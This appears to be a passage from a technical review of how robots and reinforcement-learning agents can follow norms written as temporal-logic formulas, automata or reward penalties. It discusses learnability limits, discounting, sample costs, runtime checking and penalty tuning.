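The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, and a designer can often avoid it. For example, if every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.001, any given outcome will occur at least once in 4,603 tries with at least 99 percent probability. Algorithms given this minimum probability can provide PAC guarantees. The theorem also doesn't affect planners like Kasenberg and Scheutz's, which assume all the probabilities are known.

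### What discounting and deadlines change

The theorem does not apply to discounted rewards because they give little weight to rare or distant violations. Suppose entering the forbidden room has a penalty of 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and p is one in a million. The wrong button then has an expected discounted penalty of about 0.0001. If ε is 0.01, both buttons count as near-optimal, so the learner does not need to tell them apart. A violation penalty derived from a formula has the same advantage, since it is an ordinary discounted reward on the product states.

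A fixed time limit works in a similar way. Over 1,000 steps, the wrong button leads to the forbidden room with a probability of only about 0.001. The designer has to set a maximum length for every episode even if the norm is written in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences, because LTLf requires sequences to be finite but sets no maximum length.

These solutions change what the robot is trying to do. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues summarise an impossibility result by Alur and colleagues. Without knowledge of the environment, no method of translating the goal "eventually reach this state" into discounted rewards can guarantee the same best policies, or even that a near-optimal policy for the rewards is near-optimal for the goal. For example, suppose a robot can return a key by a one-step route that works 90 percent of the time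 and otherwise loses the key, or by a longer route that always works. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot prefers the risky route once the safe one takes 12 steps or more. A discount factor closer to 1 can fix this case, but the robot will still prefer the risky route if the safe one is long enough.

Yang and colleagues note that learning algorithms also lack guarantees for ordinary rewards averaged over an infinite future, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment, so logical notation is not the cause of the problem. In both cases, events that the agent has not yet seen, however rare, can determine the value of a policy.

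Several methods approximate the LTL objective by adding settings, such as a discount factor. The learned policy becomes optimal for the formula as these settings approach a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats such objectives as proxies for the formula, because no algorithm can reach the limit. It also reports that the earliest of these methods, from 2014, used a translation that was not entirely correct, and that other researchers found counterexamples five years later.

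### Recent progress on learning

The algorithm in the 2026 paper by Palasamudram and colleagues has no fixed number of samples, but it is still guaranteed to reach an optimal policy eventually. In each stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. It then samples the environment, builds a partial model and computes a policy from that model.

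1. The assumed minimum eventually falls below the true one. If the true minimum is 0.001, this happens at stage 10. From then on, each stage has a PAC guarantee.
2. Later, ε falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best. At that point, any policy within ε of the best is itself optimal.
3. The failure probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

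After some stage, the algorithm produces only optimal policies. The proof covers goals of reaching a state, and standard constructions reduce other LTL formulas to such goals. But the agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because that depends on probabilities it doesn't know. The theorem is therefore little help to a designer deciding whether a robot is ready for a real house.

Palasamudram and colleagues compare this with a 2025 algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues, whose guarantee still allows infinitely many non-optimal policies. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives nearly optimal sample counts for goals that require an agent to keep returning to certain states under a constraint. It assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state, and it leaves multiple constraints, which a robot with several norms would need,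 for future work.

Automata also affect how much experience an agent needs. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples needed for episodes of length H is proportional to SAH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Four three-state automata multiply S by 81, so an agent that learns about each product state separately may need 81 times as many samples.

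Much of this increase is avoidable because the automata are already known. When the robot walks from the kitchen to the hall, it can work out what the same step would have meant if a key had been out. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the LTL formula to create these counterfactual experiences. Its algorithm converges to the best policy for the formula if its settings are suitable. The proof applies only to environments with discrete states and actions, so it doesn't cover most of what a robot arm does.

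### Checking norms while the agent acts

A policy trained with penalties has no norms to check when it acts. An agent that uses automata has to update one automaton for each norm, usually by looking up an entry in a table. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner also revises its past suspensions after every step. With ten three-state automata, it may compare up to 59,049 candidate product states each time.

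A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic runs in time proportional to the size of the rule set. In the Pac-Man tests of Neufeld and colleagues, the rule set rarely exceeded 50 rules, and the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97 on a laptop. When Pac-Man had no compliant action, the search for the lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average and up to 114. A robot that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each decision. The average check would take about 1 percent of that time, but the slowest searches, which happen when the robot has no compliant action, would exceed it.

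Part of this speed comes from keeping the rule set small. For each position, the supervisor generates a new set of rules linking moves to eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues found this faster than giving the prover every possible rule at once.

Their algorithm for turning deontic rules into LTL runs the prover before training, so the agent doesn't need it later. But the algorithm has to run the prover on every possible set of true propositions. The description of the Merchant game has 29 propositions, which would give 2²⁹, or about 537 million, sets. At 1.1 milliseconds per set, the prover would need almost seven days.

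A designer could avoid most of that work by checking fewer sets of propositions. The formula for the pacifist merchant's ban on dangerous areas mentions only three propositions, which form eight sets. In a known environment, the designer could also check only the sets that occur there. The house with 10,000 states has at most 10,000 such sets, and the prover would check them in 11 seconds. The exponential running time therefore comes from trying every set of propositions, while the deontic reasoning itself is fast.

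### Choosing and retuning numbers

Rewards need the fewest product states in the table, but the table leaves out the work of finding the right reward values. A designer who tunes penalties by trial and error has to retrain the agent for each trial. Trying every combination of five values for each of four penalties takes 625 training runs, and with ten penalties it takes almost 10 million. Nobody would try them all, but tuning one penalty at a time may not work either, because changing one can mean another has to be retuned.

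The right weights also depend heavily on context. The smallest sufficient weight for the merchant's norm against dangerous areas was 57.5 in one set of norms and 2.9 in another, although the game settings differed too. If a designer reused the 2.9 weight in the first case, the merchant would go through more danger than necessary.

Computing the weights avoids these trials, but the calculation can also be very long. In the worst case, the convex hull contains a point for every deterministic policy. The house with 10,000 states and 5 actions has 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such policies before the designer adds any automata. The calculation that produced the weight of 57.5 took about two and a half hours on one processor core, though it covered only two norms. Neufeld and colleagues call the calculations for their other two case studies fairly trivial. Only the slow case required keeping track of a deadline, which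 may be part of the reason.

A change in the environment can also make a penalty too small, as happened in the simulated shop when the trinket became more valuable, and someone has to notice this. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner would not need new weights when the trinket's value changed, because it keeps the task reward separate from the norms, but its designer still has to weigh the norms against one another.

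### Memory or notation

The number of states grows because the agent has to remember past events, whichever notation the designer uses. A reward machine that tracks ten borrowed keys needs as many states as ten automata built from LTL formulas, as does a state description in which a designer records the same facts by hand. For norms that need no memory, a formula adds no more states than a penalty does. Notation matters mainly because a designer can overlook how much memory a short formula requires, as with the guard robot, but would notice after writing the first few dozen states of a reward machine by hand.

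The other major difficulties come from choices about method. The 5,120 actions result from deciding in advance which norms to suspend, and the lack of learning guarantees results from optimizing over an unlimited future without discounting it. Tuning is needed because norms and other goals are put on a single scale. Designers can make each of these choices differently and still write their norms as formulas.

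Designers can also greatly reduce the computation by simplifying the norm itself. If a robot may borrow five keys and must return each one by closing time, it has to remember which of 32 possible sets of keys is out. If it must also return them in the order it borrowed them, it has to remember that order too, which raises the number of possibilities to 326, whether the designer uses a formula or a reward.
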